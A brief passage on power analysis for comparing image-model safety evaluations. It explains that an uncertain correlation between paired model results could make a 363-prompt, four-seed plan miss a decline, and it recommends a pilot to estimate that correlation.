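The correlation is the least supported assumption, since no published image safety test seems to report it. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the plan with 363 prompts and four seeds would fail to detect the fall about half the time. A pilot for a comparison should therefore run both models on the same prompts to estimate the correlation.
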